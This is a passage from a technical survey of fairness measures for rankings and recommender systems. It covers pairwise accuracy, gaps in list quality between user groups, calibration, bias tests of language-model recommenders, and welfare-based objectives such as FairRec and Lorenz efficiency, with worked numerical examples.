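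For the six candidates, this would mean comparing C (0.80) with D (0.79). If the scores are accurate, the sorted list passes this test, although it fails the between-group test by the widest possible margin.

The researchers tested the measure on film ratings. The original ranking undervalued documentaries by 0.278, and calibrating the scores for each genre reduced this to 0.066. Raising every documentary's score by a third of a standard deviation brought the figure to 0.006, with no significant change in NDCG.

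Korevaar and colleagues leave the dispute open. Equal error rates may require a system to rank some items higher than the evidence supports, while calibrated scores can hide very unfair decisions. The group-average model above is an example of the second problem, because it leaves no close pairs to compare when the groups' click rates are far apart. Matched pairs are better for testing whether a model's scores are biased, and between-group accuracy is better for testing whether users who want a minority's items can reach them.

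### Group labels, and what the test leaves out

A re-ranker like LinkedIn's needs the group of every candidate each time it builds a list. Beutel and colleagues had group labels for only a small percentage of items, but their method needs labels only for the pairs used in training and measurement, not when the recommender serves a request. Ekstrand and colleagues similarly note that exposure measures in their original form need data on the complete ranking. These lighter data requirements are a strong practical argument for pairwise fairness on platforms that do not record their providers' race or gender.

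The test does not measure how much exposure a group gets in total. If few users want a group's songs, a service can rank those songs correctly every time and still give their artists almost no listeners. The test also covers only items that the retrieval stage has found. Beutel and colleagues assume that this stage is fair "in some sense" but do not say what that would mean.

Clicks can also reflect prejudice. If some employers never contact women, the data will lack pairs in which a woman should have ranked higher, so a ranking that is unfair to women can still pass the fairness check. Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2024) note in *Fair Pairs* that when people compare candidates directly, their biases also carry over into the resulting ranking. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019) propose an alternative, pairwise statistical parity, in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*. It ignores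 clicks and requires each group to rank higher in half of the mixed pairs, so it has much the same strengths and weaknesses as equal exposure.

Fabris, Silvello and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Fairness in Ranking as a Dissatisfaction Measure*, interpret each error as the grievance of a provider who finds a less relevant item from the other group ranked above their own. On that reading, the usual measure has two faults. It gives a mistake at place 900 the same weight as one at the top, and it divides each group's errors by a different number of pairs. If the ideal list is A1, B1, A2, A3 and the system swaps A1 with A2, each group keeps the same places and has one grievance. But group A should have ranked higher in only one cross-group pair and group B in two, so the error rates are 100% for A and 50% for B.

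Their own measure weights each grievance by the visibility of the item that benefited and uses the same divisor for both groups. They tested it on a list of American startup founders ranked by funding, with nine men for every woman. They used FA\*IR to require that women make up at least half of every prefix down to a chosen place. Women gained a lot of exposure, yet the difference in dissatisfaction between the groups stayed far below 0.1 on a scale that runs to 1. The women who moved up had raised more money than most of the men, so most men had no grievance.

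### Limits instead of a fixed penalty

Beutel and colleagues' penalty has no setting for how much accuracy to give up. Narasimhan and colleagues, also at Google, instead set the largest permitted gap between groups and adjust the penalty during training, as Liu and colleagues later did for exposure. Their method handles any number of groups, as well as continuous attributes such as age. The table shows overall pairwise accuracy on new data, followed by the gap between groups. The limit on this gap during training was 0.01.

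| Data | No fairness rule | Fixed penalty | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.92, gap 0.28 | 0.84, gap 0.04 | 0.86, gap 0.01 |
| Business search (chains and others) | 0.70, gap 0.06 | 0.69, gap 0.05 | 0.68, gap 0.00 |
| Toxic comments (with or without the word "gay") | 0.97, gap 0.10 | 0.95, gap 0.01 | 0.96, gap 0.01 |
| Expert search (gender) | 0.53, gap 0.96 | 0.55, gap 0.09 | 0.54, gap 0.10 |
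| High-crime areas (share of black residents) | 0.93, gap 0.18 | 0.91, gap 0.10 | 0.81, gap 0.04 |

Neither method is always better. On the crime data, the limit reduced the gap much more than the penalty did, but it also lowered accuracy by 0.12. In the expert search, the unrestricted model used gender as a strong predictor of expertise and often ranked women above men. Both methods slightly improved accuracy there, but the gap on new data was still about ten times the limit set in training.

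Narasimhan and colleagues also warn that comparisons between items from different groups can be less reliable than comparisons within a group. Sports fans can judge sports videos and cooks can judge cooking videos, but few people can judge a sports video against a cooking video. A platform with unreliable cross-group comparisons might require only that ranking accuracy be equal within each group.

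### Several models and many users

Large recommenders often multiply the outputs of several models, such as the chance of a click and the expected rating after it. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019) shows that models that are each pairwise-fair can be unfair when combined. In its example, two models each have 50% between-group accuracy for both groups, but when their scores are multiplied, the accuracy is 50% for one group and 0% for the other.

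In a working recommender with three such models, accuracy was 0.586 for one group and 0.741 for the other, a gap of 0.155. In simulations, correcting any single model left a gap of at least 0.074, while correcting all three reduced it to about 0.02. Training all three with a fairness penalty reduced the gap to 0.013. Separate teams can therefore work on their own models, as long as someone checks the combined ranking.

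Pooling pairs from many users can also suggest a bias opposite to the one in each user's list. *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* (Prost, Packer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which every user sees the relevant blue items above the relevant orange ones, yet blue appears disadvantaged because its average place across users is 4.7, compared with 4.3 for orange. This happens because the recommender puts relevant items lower for casual users, and blue items are relevant mostly to casual users.

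The random-pair experiment cannot settle this directly, because it reveals at most one relevant item per user. Prost and colleagues instead reweight the data so that both groups' items come from similar mixes of users. This separates unfair ordering within lists from poor recommendations for some users. The pooled gap is still worth reporting, because providers whose audience gets worse recommendations lose clicks even when the ordering within each list is fair.

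### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers often use the name xAUC for between-group accuracy when a model ranks everyone on one scale, such as credit risk. *FairPOT* (2025) adjusts a model's scores to balance the xAUC gap against overall accuracy. If a group has no positive cases in the data, the paper's formula sets that group's figure to zero, even though there are no valid pairs to compare. An auditor could mistake the resulting gap for severe unfairness, so scores for small groups should be reported with the number of valid pairs.

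*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) addresses training with unreliable group labels. Even if pairwise fairness needs only a sample of labels, mistakes in that sample affect both the penalty and the test.

*A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) lists pairwise fairness as a third standard view of fairness, beside group shares and exposure. It describes a ranking as fair in this sense if disadvantaged people are not systematically placed below less-qualified members of the privileged group. This is looser than the 2019 definition, which compares errors in both directions. A ranking with many errors against the privileged group and none against the disadvantaged group would meet the 2026 definition but not the 2019 one.

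## Giving different users equally good lists

Most of the rules so far protect the people being ranked, but a site can also serve some of its users worse than others. Suppose a site shows every employer the same six candidates, ordered from A to F. If A is the only suitable candidate for large employers and F is the only one for small employers, the list's NDCG is 1 for large employers and 0.356 for small ones. Measuring the exposure of male and female candidates would not reveal this gap.

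### Errors in predicted ratings

Early measures looked at predicted ratings instead of lists. Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, use the example of a university that recommends courses on the basis of students' ratings. Most ratings of computer science courses come from men, so a model may underestimate how much a woman would like one, even if every recorded rating is honest. For course *j*, let *e*ⱼ be the women's average predicted rating minus their average actual rating, and let *m*ⱼ be the same difference for men. Over *n* courses, the four measures are:

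$$U_{\text{value}}=\frac1n\sum_j|e_j-m_j|,\qquad U_{\text{absolute}}=\frac1n\sum_j\bigl||e_j|-|m_j|\bigr|$$

$$U_{\text{under}}=\frac1n\sum_j\bigl|\max(0,-e_j)-\max(0,-m_j)\bigr|,\qquad U_{\text{over}}=\frac1n\sum_j\bigl|\max(0,e_j)-\max(0,m_j)\bigr|$$

For a single course, they behave as follows:

| Women's error | Men's error | Value | Absolute | Underestimation | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
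| −0.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute unfairness ignores the direction of errors, so it is zero in the first row, where the model steers men towards the course and women away from it. Underestimation matters most when a missed recommendation is harmful, such as when a gifted student never hears of a subject. Overestimation matters when users spend a lot of time checking poor suggestions.

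Absolute unfairness also detects less than Yao and Huang suggest. They say that if predictions are off by 2 points in either direction for women and by at most 1 point for men, absolute unfairness is high while value unfairness may be low. But its formula averages a group's errors on each course before removing the sign, so errors of +2 and −2 cancel out. Absolute unfairness can never exceed value unfairness, because the gap between two numbers' absolute values is never larger than the gap between the numbers themselves.

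They tested the measures on 400 simulated students and 300 courses, with 20% of the women and 80% of the men enjoying science and technology. Adding value unfairness to the training loss reduced it from 0.649 to 0.245 and also reduced prediction error from 0.317 to 0.130. Penalising any difference between the groups' average predictions, a form of demographic parity, instead raised value unfairness to 0.697. Parity is a poor target when tastes differ, as they do in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings where women rate musicals 3.79 on average and men 3.58. On these real ratings, the value penalty reduced value unfairness only from 0.234 to 0.223.

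Rating errors are a poor guide to what users of a top-K list experience. If a model underrates every film by half a point for women only, value unfairness is 0.5, yet every woman gets the same list as she would with correct ratings. An error on a film that nobody would be shown also counts as much as one on a film near the top. Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022) found in *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* that the group with less accurate rating predictions can still get better lists. On MovieLens, a method that relies on users with similar histories gave the larger age group better lists (NDCG 0.028 higher) but less accurate rating predictions (error 0.047 higher).

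### Gaps in list quality

Later work therefore mostly compares the average quality of the lists that two groups of users get:

$$\text{gap}=\Bigl|\operatorname*{mean}_{u\in Z_1}\text{NDCG@}K(u)-\operatorname*{mean}_{u\in Z_2}\text{NDCG@}K(u)\Bigr|$$

Researchers usually hide part of each user's history and check how high the recommender ranks the hidden items. (Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, includes a score that compares pairs of individual users instead.)

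Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, compared recommendation quality across demographic groups, using film ratings and listening records from the music site Last.fm. Quality differed between groups, but the larger group did not always get the better lists. Retraining the recommenders on samples with equal numbers of interactions from women and men reduced the gender gap. A replication, *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021), found that quality falls with age and is lower for women. The best predictors of quality were how much people used the service and how popular their tastes were, so part of the gender and age gaps may reflect differences in use and taste.

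#### Active and less active users

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, compared the most active 5% of users with everyone else, using Amazon ratings of beauty, grocery and health products. With a neural recommender called NeuMF, NDCG@10 for groceries was 0.683 for the active users and 0.361 for the rest. Both scores are high partly because the test ranked each user's hidden purchases against only 100 random products, not the whole catalogue.

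To narrow the gap, they start from a longer list for each user and choose *K* items from it:

$$\max_W\sum_i\sum_j W_{ij}S_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Bigl|\operatorname*{mean}_{i\in Z_1}M(W_i)-\operatorname*{mean}_{i\in Z_2}M(W_i)\Bigr|\le\varepsilon,\qquad\sum_jW_{ij}=K$$

*W*ᵢⱼ is 1 if user *i* is shown item *j* and 0 otherwise, *S*ᵢⱼ is the model's score, and *M* is the quality of the user's list, measured here by F1, which combines the share of shown items that the user wanted with the share of wanted items that the list shows. In the grocery test, this cut the NDCG gap from 0.322 to 0.109 and raised average NDCG from 0.389 to 0.401.

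However, *M* depends on which items the user wanted, and a live site does not have this information. Rahmani and Dehghan (2022), in *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*, classify the program as one that assumes access to the true relevance labels. This makes the rise in average quality much less impressive, because a re-ranker that has these labels can easily improve a list.

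#### What the replications found

Rahmani and Dehghan repeated the experiment with estimated relevance, using eight datasets, six recommenders and two ways of grouping users. The gap still shrank by 42% on average, and NDCG rose by about 4%. The gains were smallest on the Amazon data, the setting of the original study.

The gap between users depended heavily on how they were grouped. On Last.fm, NeuMF gave the most active 5% an NDCG of 0.039 and everyone else 0.042, so the less active users had no disadvantage to correct. When the researchers instead separated out the 20% of users with the largest number of popular items in their histories, that group scored 0.068 and the rest scored 0.035. They consider this grouping more general and say that it does not depend on the length of a user's history. That is doubtful, because the grouping counts popular items instead of measuring their share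 of the history, so users with long histories qualify more easily.

Boratto and colleagues found 15 methods of reducing unfairness to users but could reproduce only eight. Most made little difference. The table shows two of them, tested on gender. The gap is positive when the larger gender group gets better lists and negative when the smaller one does.

| Method and data | NDCG before and after | Gap before and after |
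|---|---|---|
| Balanced training sample, MovieLens | 0.140, 0.134 | 0.038, 0.030 |
| Balanced training sample, Last.fm | 0.287, 0.286 | −0.127, −0.116 |
| Re-ranking by Li and colleagues, MovieLens | 0.112, 0.112 | 0.016, 0.013 |
| Re-ranking by Li and colleagues, Last.fm | 0.246, 0.245 | −0.076, −0.049 |

The first two rows use a recommender based on similar items, and the last two use matrix factorisation, which predicts tastes from a short list of numbers for each user and item. When the groups were based on age, the same re-ranking widened the Last.fm gap from −0.044 to −0.060. The Last.fm sample had only 268 users, so its large gaps are weak evidence about music services in general. Still, the negative gaps are a reason not to assume that the minority always gets worse lists.

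### Matching the mix of a user's tastes

A list can score well on accuracy and still leave out part of what a user likes. Suppose 70% of the films someone has watched are dramas and 30% are comedies, and the recommender knows nothing else about their tastes. They are then more likely to enjoy any given drama than any given comedy, so the most accurate list of ten contains only dramas. In *Calibrated Recommendations* (2018), Harald Steck of Netflix proposed that the list should match the mix in the user's history, here seven dramas and three comedies. He called this calibration, which is different from the calibrated scores in matched-pair tests.

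If *p*(*g*) is genre *g*'s share of the user's history and *q*(*g*) is its share of the list, Steck measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$C(p,q)=\sum_g p(g)\ln\frac{p(g)}{\tilde q(g)},\qquad \tilde q(g)=(1-\alpha)\,q(g)+\alpha\,p(g)$$

A small α, such as 0.01, prevents division by zero when a genre is missing from the list. For the user above:

| Dramas and comedies in a list of ten | Divergence |
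|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1.134 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.149 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.028 |
| 7 and 3 | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.081 |

Adding the first comedy removes most of the penalty. Steck's re-ranker builds the list one item at a time, choosing the item that most increases (1 − λ) times the total predicted score minus λ times the divergence. A higher λ puts more weight on matching the mix.

The divergence ignores order, as does a minimum share counted over the whole list. It is zero even if the three comedies are at places 8 to 10, where they get only 20% of the exposure. Weighting each place in *q* would correct this. A calibrated list can also contain bad comedies, so the divergence cannot replace NDCG. A user who wants to discover something new may not want a list that matches their past choices.

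#### Niche tastes and popular lists

The same idea applies to popularity. Rahmani and Dehghan compare the average popularity of the items in a group's lists with that of the items in its users' histories:

$$\Delta\text{GAP}=\frac{\text{GAP}_{\text{lists}}-\text{GAP}_{\text{histories}}}{\text{GAP}_{\text{histories}}}$$

Zero means that the lists are as popular as the users' own choices. On Last.fm, the results before re-ranking were:

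| Recommender | The 20% with the most popular items | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Same popular music for everyone | +27% | +146% |
| BPR (trained on pairs of items) | +4% | +102% |
| NeuMF | +4% | +98% |
| Poisson factorisation | −39% | −19% |

NeuMF's lists suited fans of popular music almost perfectly, but gave everyone else music about twice as popular as what they had chosen. Poisson factorisation, which recommends many more obscure items, had the opposite fault. Re-ranking to equalise NDCG barely helped, and NeuMF still gave the other users music 96% more popular than their own choices. A site can therefore narrow the gap in accuracy and still give people with unusual tastes lists that are too mainstream.

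### Changing a user's stated gender or age

Counterfactual fairness asks whether a user would have got the same list if their gender or age had been different. Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed the idea for predictions about people in 2017. Applied to recommendation, it requires, for a user with attribute *z* and other characteristics *x*,

$$P(L_{z}=\ell\mid x,z)=P(L_{z'}=\ell\mid x,z)$$

for every possible list ℓ and every alternative value *z*′. Here *L*_z′ is the list the user would have got if the attribute had been *z*′.

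This is difficult to test, because a woman who had been born male might also have watched different films. A full test needs a causal model of how gender affects viewing. Most experiments instead swap only the stated gender and keep the viewing history fixed. A recommender that never receives users' gender passes this simpler test automatically, even if it infers gender from their histories and gives women poor recommendations.

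Removing the influence of gender from predicted ratings can make their accuracy less equal between gender groups. Boratto and colleagues tested a method that makes predicted ratings statistically independent of gender. On MovieLens, it reduced the difference between the groups' distributions of predictions from 0.056 to 0.032. But the gap in rating error grew from 0.029 to 0.046, to the disadvantage of the smaller gender group.

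### Language models as recommenders

Swapping attributes is easy when the recommender is a large language model, because the user's gender or age is part of the written request. *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (2023), by Jizhi Zhang and colleagues, introduced FaiRLLM, a benchmark that tested ChatGPT's music and film recommendations this way for eight attributes, including gender, age, race and religion. The benchmark compared the list for each stated identity with the list from a neutral request, which stated none. It measured unfairness as the difference between the highest and lowest similarity to the neutral list, or as the spread of the similarities. ChatGPT's lists were closer to the neutral list for some identities than for others.

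This comparison can miss large differences. Suppose the neutral list has ten films, and women's lists contain the first five while men's contain the other five. Both are equally similar to the neutral list, so the score is perfect, even though women and men may get no films in common.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, compare the two identities' lists directly. They gave six open language models a user's history of up to 20 films, books or games and asked for ten recommendations. Paired requests differed only in a phrase such as "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man". They measured the change as 1 minus the rank-biased overlap, a similarity score that gives more weight to agreement near the top. Zero means identical lists. Averaged over the six models, the changes were:

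| Items | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.453 | 0.631 | 0.707 |
| Books | 0.684 | 0.817 | 0.836 |
| Games | 0.676 | 0.582 | 0.406 |

These are large changes for users with identical histories. But the main results have no baseline, such as the effect of stating that the user is left-handed. Language models can react to small changes in wording, so it is unclear how much of the change is specific to gender, age or race. Lu and colleagues also measured how well each list matched the genres in the user's history. For films, the match differed between women and men by 0.03 to 0.24, depending on the model. These are absolute differences, so they do not show which group got the better lists.

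#### Changes inside the model

They also compared the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a request, at four depths. Changes in the activations were only weakly related to changes in the lists (average correlations were between 0.04 and 0.22). For some users, the activations changed by a relatively large amount while the lists stayed similar. Lu and colleagues call this silent internal bias, which checking the lists cannot detect.

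"Bias" is a strong word for this internal change, because a model that reads a different word will have different activations, and a user whose list does not change has lost nothing. The result is more useful as a warning that anyone who tries to remove gender from a model still needs to check the recommendations. When the researchers edited the activations of a 32-billion-parameter model to suppress gender, the internal change for films fell by a factor of about eight, but the change in the lists rose from 0.359 to 0.764. The lists also became less stable in the other two cases they measured. Three further cases in their comparison are estimates.

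### Unfair or just personalised

A recommender is meant to give different people different lists, so a difference between women's and men's lists is not enough to show unfairness. Yao and Huang's objection to parity applies here too, because if women like musicals more, showing them more musicals is good service. Different lists are harder to justify when two users have the same history and differ only in stated gender, since the model is then relying on a generalisation about women or men. That generalisation may help a new user with no history, but it should matter less once the site has recorded twenty of their choices.

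Earlier recommendations also partly shape taste. If a university rarely suggests engineering courses to women, few women will rate them, and the missing ratings will look like a lack of interest. The stakes also matter. *Fairness in Recommender Systems* gives the example of an employment site that mainly recommends lower-paid jobs to certain groups. It notes that job discrimination is publicly debated, but finds little sign of a similar debate about niche films. It also observes that most papers do not explain why the difference they measure is wrong.

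Vassøy and Langseth (2023) leave the gap between active and less active users out of their survey, *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, because they regard it as part of the long-established problem of serving people about whom a system has little data. That is reasonable where users differ only in how long they have used the site, but less convincing where activity depends on income or age, or where people use the site less because its suggestions were poor.

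### Closing the gap by making some users worse off

A gap shrinks when the worse-served group gets better lists or the better-served group gets worse ones. Philosophers call the second route levelling down, and object that it makes some people worse off without helping anyone. In the example of the two kinds of employer, the site could reduce the gap to zero by giving small employers their own list with F at the top, so that everyone has an NDCG of 1. It could also do so by moving A to last place on the large employers' list, so that everyone has 0.356.

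Much of the improvement Li and colleagues report came from lowering quality for active users. In the grocery test, active users' NDCG fell from 0.683 to 0.500, which accounts for 86% of the reduction in the gap, while everyone else's rose from 0.361 to 0.392. Li and colleagues defend the result on the grounds that less active users are the large majority, so the average rose.

That defence fails here because one group's gain did not require the other's loss. The re-ranker chooses each user's items from that user's own list, so a worse list for one shopper does not make a better one possible for another. If the site had kept the active users' original lists and given everyone else the new ones, average NDCG would have been about 0.416 instead of 0.401. The gap would have been larger, at 0.292, but the active users would not have lost 0.18.

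When one model serves everybody, training it to suit one group may make it less accurate for another. A smaller gap in quality between groups can also be misleading. Boratto and colleagues tested a recommender that draws on equal numbers of similar users from each age group. On MovieLens, the gap fell from 0.022 to 0.014, but average NDCG fell from 0.084 to 0.048, so the gap grew as a share of average quality.

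A better rule for most sites is to improve the lists of the worst-served group without letting any other group's quality fall below an agreed level. Reporting each group's NDCG alongside the gap between groups would at least show when the gap has narrowed because better-served users got worse lists. Equality between users matters more when they compete for something scarce, such as a job or a flat, because a better list for one user can then reduce another's chances. Some systems that balance users' interests against providers' therefore also limit envy, meaning how much any user would prefer another's list to their own.

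## Weighing users and providers in one objective

A site that gives small providers more exposure usually has to show users some items they want less. Suppose it can choose between two policies. Policy A gives users a total benefit of 10 and gives two providers exposure of 9 and 1. Policy B gives users a total benefit of 9.5 and gives each provider exposure of 5. Users get 5% less benefit under B, and the smaller provider gets five times as much exposure. Neither policy is better for everyone, so the choice depends on how the site combines the two aims.

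### Four ways to combine the aims

The most common way is a weighted sum, also called scalarisation. The site gives weight 1 − *w* to user benefit and weight *w* to a score for the providers, then picks the policy with the highest total. If the providers' score is the sum of the natural logarithms of their exposure, the totals are:

$$A:\;10(1-w)+w(\ln 9+\ln 1)=10(1-w)+2.197w$$

$$B:\;9.5(1-w)+w(\ln 5+\ln 5)=9.5(1-w)+3.219w$$

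B wins when 1.022*w* is greater than 0.5(1 − *w*), which happens once *w* passes about 0.33.

A plain sum of provider exposure could never favour B, because the total is 10 under both policies. On most sites, the total is likewise fixed by the number of places on users' screens. The logarithm makes the division matter because each extra unit counts for less the more a provider already has. Under policy A, moving one unit from the larger provider to the smaller one adds ln 2 − ln 1 = 0.69 and takes away ln 9 − ln 8 = 0.12. Do and Usunier (2023), in *Fair allocation of exposure in recommender systems*, compare a producer who has ten views with one who has 10 million. Under the logarithm, one more view counts a million times as much for the first. Nash welfare uses the same formula but applies it to what items gain from exposure.

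A second approach maximises accuracy under a fairness constraint, as Singh and Joachims's linear program does. If each provider must get at least 4, the site has to choose B. A third approach maximises fairness while keeping accuracy at or above a minimum, as in equity of attention. If users must get at least 9.6, the site has to choose A.

The fourth approach looks for the whole Pareto frontier, the set of policies where neither aim can be improved without hurting the other. In practice, researchers run one of the other methods many times with different weights or limits and plot the results. This takes more computing, but decision-makers can see the options before choosing a weight.

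### What a weighted sum can miss

Add a policy C, which gives users 9.7 and the providers 8 and 2:

| Policy | User benefit | Provider exposure | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 and 1 | 2.197 |
| C | 9.7 | 8 and 2 | 2.773 |
| B | 9.5 | 5 and 5 | 3.219 |

C is on the frontier, since it is better for users than B and fairer to providers than A. But on a graph of user benefit against the sum of logs, C lies just below the straight line from A to B, so whatever the weight, either A or B has a higher total than C. With an accuracy floor of 9.6, C is the best choice, because B falls below the floor and C is fairer to providers than A.

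The gap disappears if the site can mix policies. Showing A on 40% of visits and B on 60% gives users 9.7, the same as C, but gives the providers average exposures of 6.6 and 3.4. The sum of logs is then 3.111, which is higher than C's, so C is no longer on the frontier. *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings* (Do and Usunier, 2022) relies on a general version of this result. When a site can mix rankings at random and each aim has constant or diminishing returns, every policy on the frontier is optimal for some set of weights.

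Mixing also makes the choice less abrupt. At the weight where A and B tie, the best policy shows B on about 39% of visits and scores higher than either A or B alone.

### FairRec: a minimum for providers, turns for users

Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *FairRec*, use a constraint, which they compare to a minimum wage. With *m* customers, *n* producers and *k* places on each customer's list, there are *mk* places to share. The highest minimum that a site can promise every producer is an equal share, rounded down:

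$$\ell=\left\lfloor\frac{mk}{n}\right\rfloor$$

Economists call this the maximin share. The algorithm then works in two phases:

1. Make ℓ copies of each product. Customers take turns in a fixed order, each picking the product that suits them best among those with copies left and not yet on their list. This continues until the copies run out or a customer finds nothing new to pick.
2. Remove the limit on copies and continue from the next customer until every list has *k* products.

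Taking turns limits envy between customers. Suppose three employers each see two of six job candidates, all three rank the candidates from A to F, and each candidate can appear in only one list. The employers first take A, B and C in turn, and then D, E and F. The third employer has C and F, worth 1.57, and envies the first, who has A and D, worth 1.61. Without A, the first employer's list would be worth 0.79, and the third employer would no longer envy the first. Patro and colleagues prove that whenever one customer envies another, removing one item from the other's list ends the envy. This is because each customer values their first pick at least as much as anyone else's second pick, and so on down the list.

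This guarantee is weak for short lists. If each list has only one item, any set of recommendations meets it, because removing that item leaves an empty list, which no one would envy.

Every producer gets some exposure, and at least *n* − *k* producers get the full minimum. The rest can fall short if a customer runs out of new products to pick in the first phase. The proof requires more producers than places on each list, and at least as many places across all lists as producers.

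#### Results on Google Local and Last.fm

Patro and colleagues tested FairRec on Google reviews of 855 New York businesses by 11,172 customers, and on the Last.fm records of 1,892 listeners and 17,632 artists. With ordinary lists of 20, the less exposed half of the businesses got 5% of all exposure when a standard model predicted relevance. The share was 32% when relevance was a business's rating divided by its distance from the customer. On Last.fm, the less exposed half of the artists got 11%. FairRec made exposure much more equal and kept nearly all of the predicted value of customers' lists. Always recommending the least exposed products also equalised exposure, but greatly reduced the value of the lists.

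The minimum was far stricter than the comparison with a minimum wage suggests. Each New York business was guaranteed 261 places, and together these guarantees took up 99.9% of the 223,440 places available. Patro and colleagues reject uniform exposure as too harsh, but guaranteeing the full maximin share is almost the same as imposing it. A site can choose to guarantee only a fraction of that share. In their tests, a lower guarantee was better for customers and popular producers but left exposure less equal.

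FairRec also treats every place on a list as equally visible, so all 261 of a business's places could be at the bottom of customers' lists. A later version, in *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (2022), swaps products between customers who envy each other. This improves customers' results and keeps the same guarantees.

### Welfare functions and Lorenz curves

A minimum does not tell the site what to do with the remaining places, or how to treat users who lose more than others. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, instead add up the welfare of every user and every item:

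$$W=(1-\lambda)\sum_{\text{users}}\psi(u_i,\alpha_1)+\lambda\sum_{\text{items}}\psi(v_j,\alpha_2)$$

Here *u*ᵢ is the value of user *i*'s list and *v*ⱼ is the exposure of item *j*. The function ψ(*x*, α) is *x*^α when α is positive, ln *x* when α is zero and −*x*^α when α is negative. Setting α to 1 gives a plain sum. Lower values put more weight on the users or items that have least, and as α approaches −∞, the rule comes closer to helping the worst-off first, then the next worst-off, and so on. The two-policy example uses this formula with λ = *w*, α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.

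Do and colleagues judge the result with the generalised Lorenz curve, which plots the running total of what people have, counting from the worst-off to the best-off. The providers' curve is 1, 10 under policy A and 5, 10 under policy B. One curve dominates another if it is at least as high everywhere and higher somewhere, so B's curve dominates A's. A ranking policy is Lorenz-efficient if no other policy could raise the users' curve or the items' curve at any point without lowering one of them somewhere. Do and colleagues define fairness as Lorenz efficiency and prove that maximising *W* achieves it whenever λ is strictly between 0 and 1 and both α values are below 1.

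By this standard, A and B are both fair if they are the only options, since users do better under A and providers do better under B. The standard rules out an option only if another would make one side better off without making the other worse off.

#### Problems with penalising inequality

Many other methods maximise user benefit minus a penalty for inequality. This is fairly safe for item exposure, because the total is fixed and any exposure taken from one item goes to another. The total benefit to users is not fixed, so a penalty on inequality between users can favour levelling down, which means making better-off users worse off without helping anyone else. Do and colleagues construct an example on a dating or friend-finding site, where users are also the items. With a strong enough penalty, the method makes everyone perfectly equal by reducing everyone's benefit to zero.

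They also criticise making exposure proportional to relevance. In some markets, penalising departures from proportionality leaves users worse off and exposure more unequal than maximising *W* would. As the penalty and the market grow, users' total benefit falls to five-sixths of what the welfare method gives them. The loss to users is a valid objection, but the objection about inequality holds only if more equal exposure is better, which someone who thinks better items deserve more exposure would reject.

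#### Computing the lists

An item's exposure depends on every user's list, so the site has to solve for all the lists together. With 1,900 users and 2,500 items, a table of probabilities for every user, item and place would have nearly 12 billion entries. Do and colleagues avoid building it by using the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an old method for maximising functions with diminishing returns. When α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, it works like this:

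1. Start with every user's list sorted by relevance, and work out each item's exposure.
2. Give each item a new score for each user, equal to (1 − λ) times its relevance plus λ divided by its current exposure. (A small constant prevents division by zero.)
3. Sort each user's items by the new scores.
4. Mix the new lists into the old ones, giving the new ones a weight of 2/(*t* + 2) at step *t*, and repeat.

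Items with little exposure get a large bonus, which shrinks as their exposure grows. Each step needs only one sort per user. The result is already a set of rankings with probabilities, so the site can skip Singh and Joachims's step of splitting a table of probabilities into rankings.

In tests on Last.fm with the 2,500 most popular artists, the welfare method served users better than FairRec or either kind of penalty at the same level of exposure inequality, when the Gini index (a common measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same) was 0.5 or lower. When Do and colleagues measured inequality by the standard deviation instead, the equal-exposure penalty did best, because it directly minimises the standard deviation. With α₁ = 0, the worst-off tenth and quarter of users did about as well as under FairRec, and users as a whole did better. These results all treat predicted preferences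 as the truth, so they compare methods of dividing exposure but do not show how listeners would respond.

### Weights that depend on rank

Do and Usunier's later paper weights people by their position in the line from worst-off to best-off. If *x*₍₁₎ is the smallest value and *x*₍ₙ₎ the largest, the generalised Gini welfare is

$$g_w(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,x_{(i)},\qquad 1=w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots\ge w_n\ge 0$$

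Equal weights give a plain sum. Weights that fall in equal steps, from 1 down to 1/*n*, reward a lower Gini index of exposure. A weight of 1 for the worst-off and 0 for everyone else gives the max-min rule, which counts only the smallest value. The two policies compare as follows:

| How provider exposure counts | A | B | B wins once *w* passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10 | 10 | never |
| Sum of logs | 2.20 | 3.22 | 0.33 |
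| Gini weights (1 and ½) | 5.5 | 7.5 | 0.20 |
| Smallest only | 1 | 5 | 0.11 |

Do and Usunier prove that these weights can produce every Lorenz-efficient policy, whereas the earlier formula's λ, α₁ and α₂ cannot. The weights also make it easier to target a particular group. A site that wants to protect the worst-served quarter of its users can put extra weight on that quarter's total, while a power such as *x*^0.5 affects everybody.

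An objective with rank-based weights is harder to maximise, because the formula changes abruptly when two people swap places in the line. Do and Usunier smooth these jumps and gradually reduce the smoothing as the algorithm runs. This takes longer than the earlier method. They used 5,000 steps instead of 1,000 on Last.fm, and 50,000 instead of 5,000 on film ratings from 15,000 users. Without smoothing, the algorithm got stuck below the best value on Last.fm but reached it on the film data.

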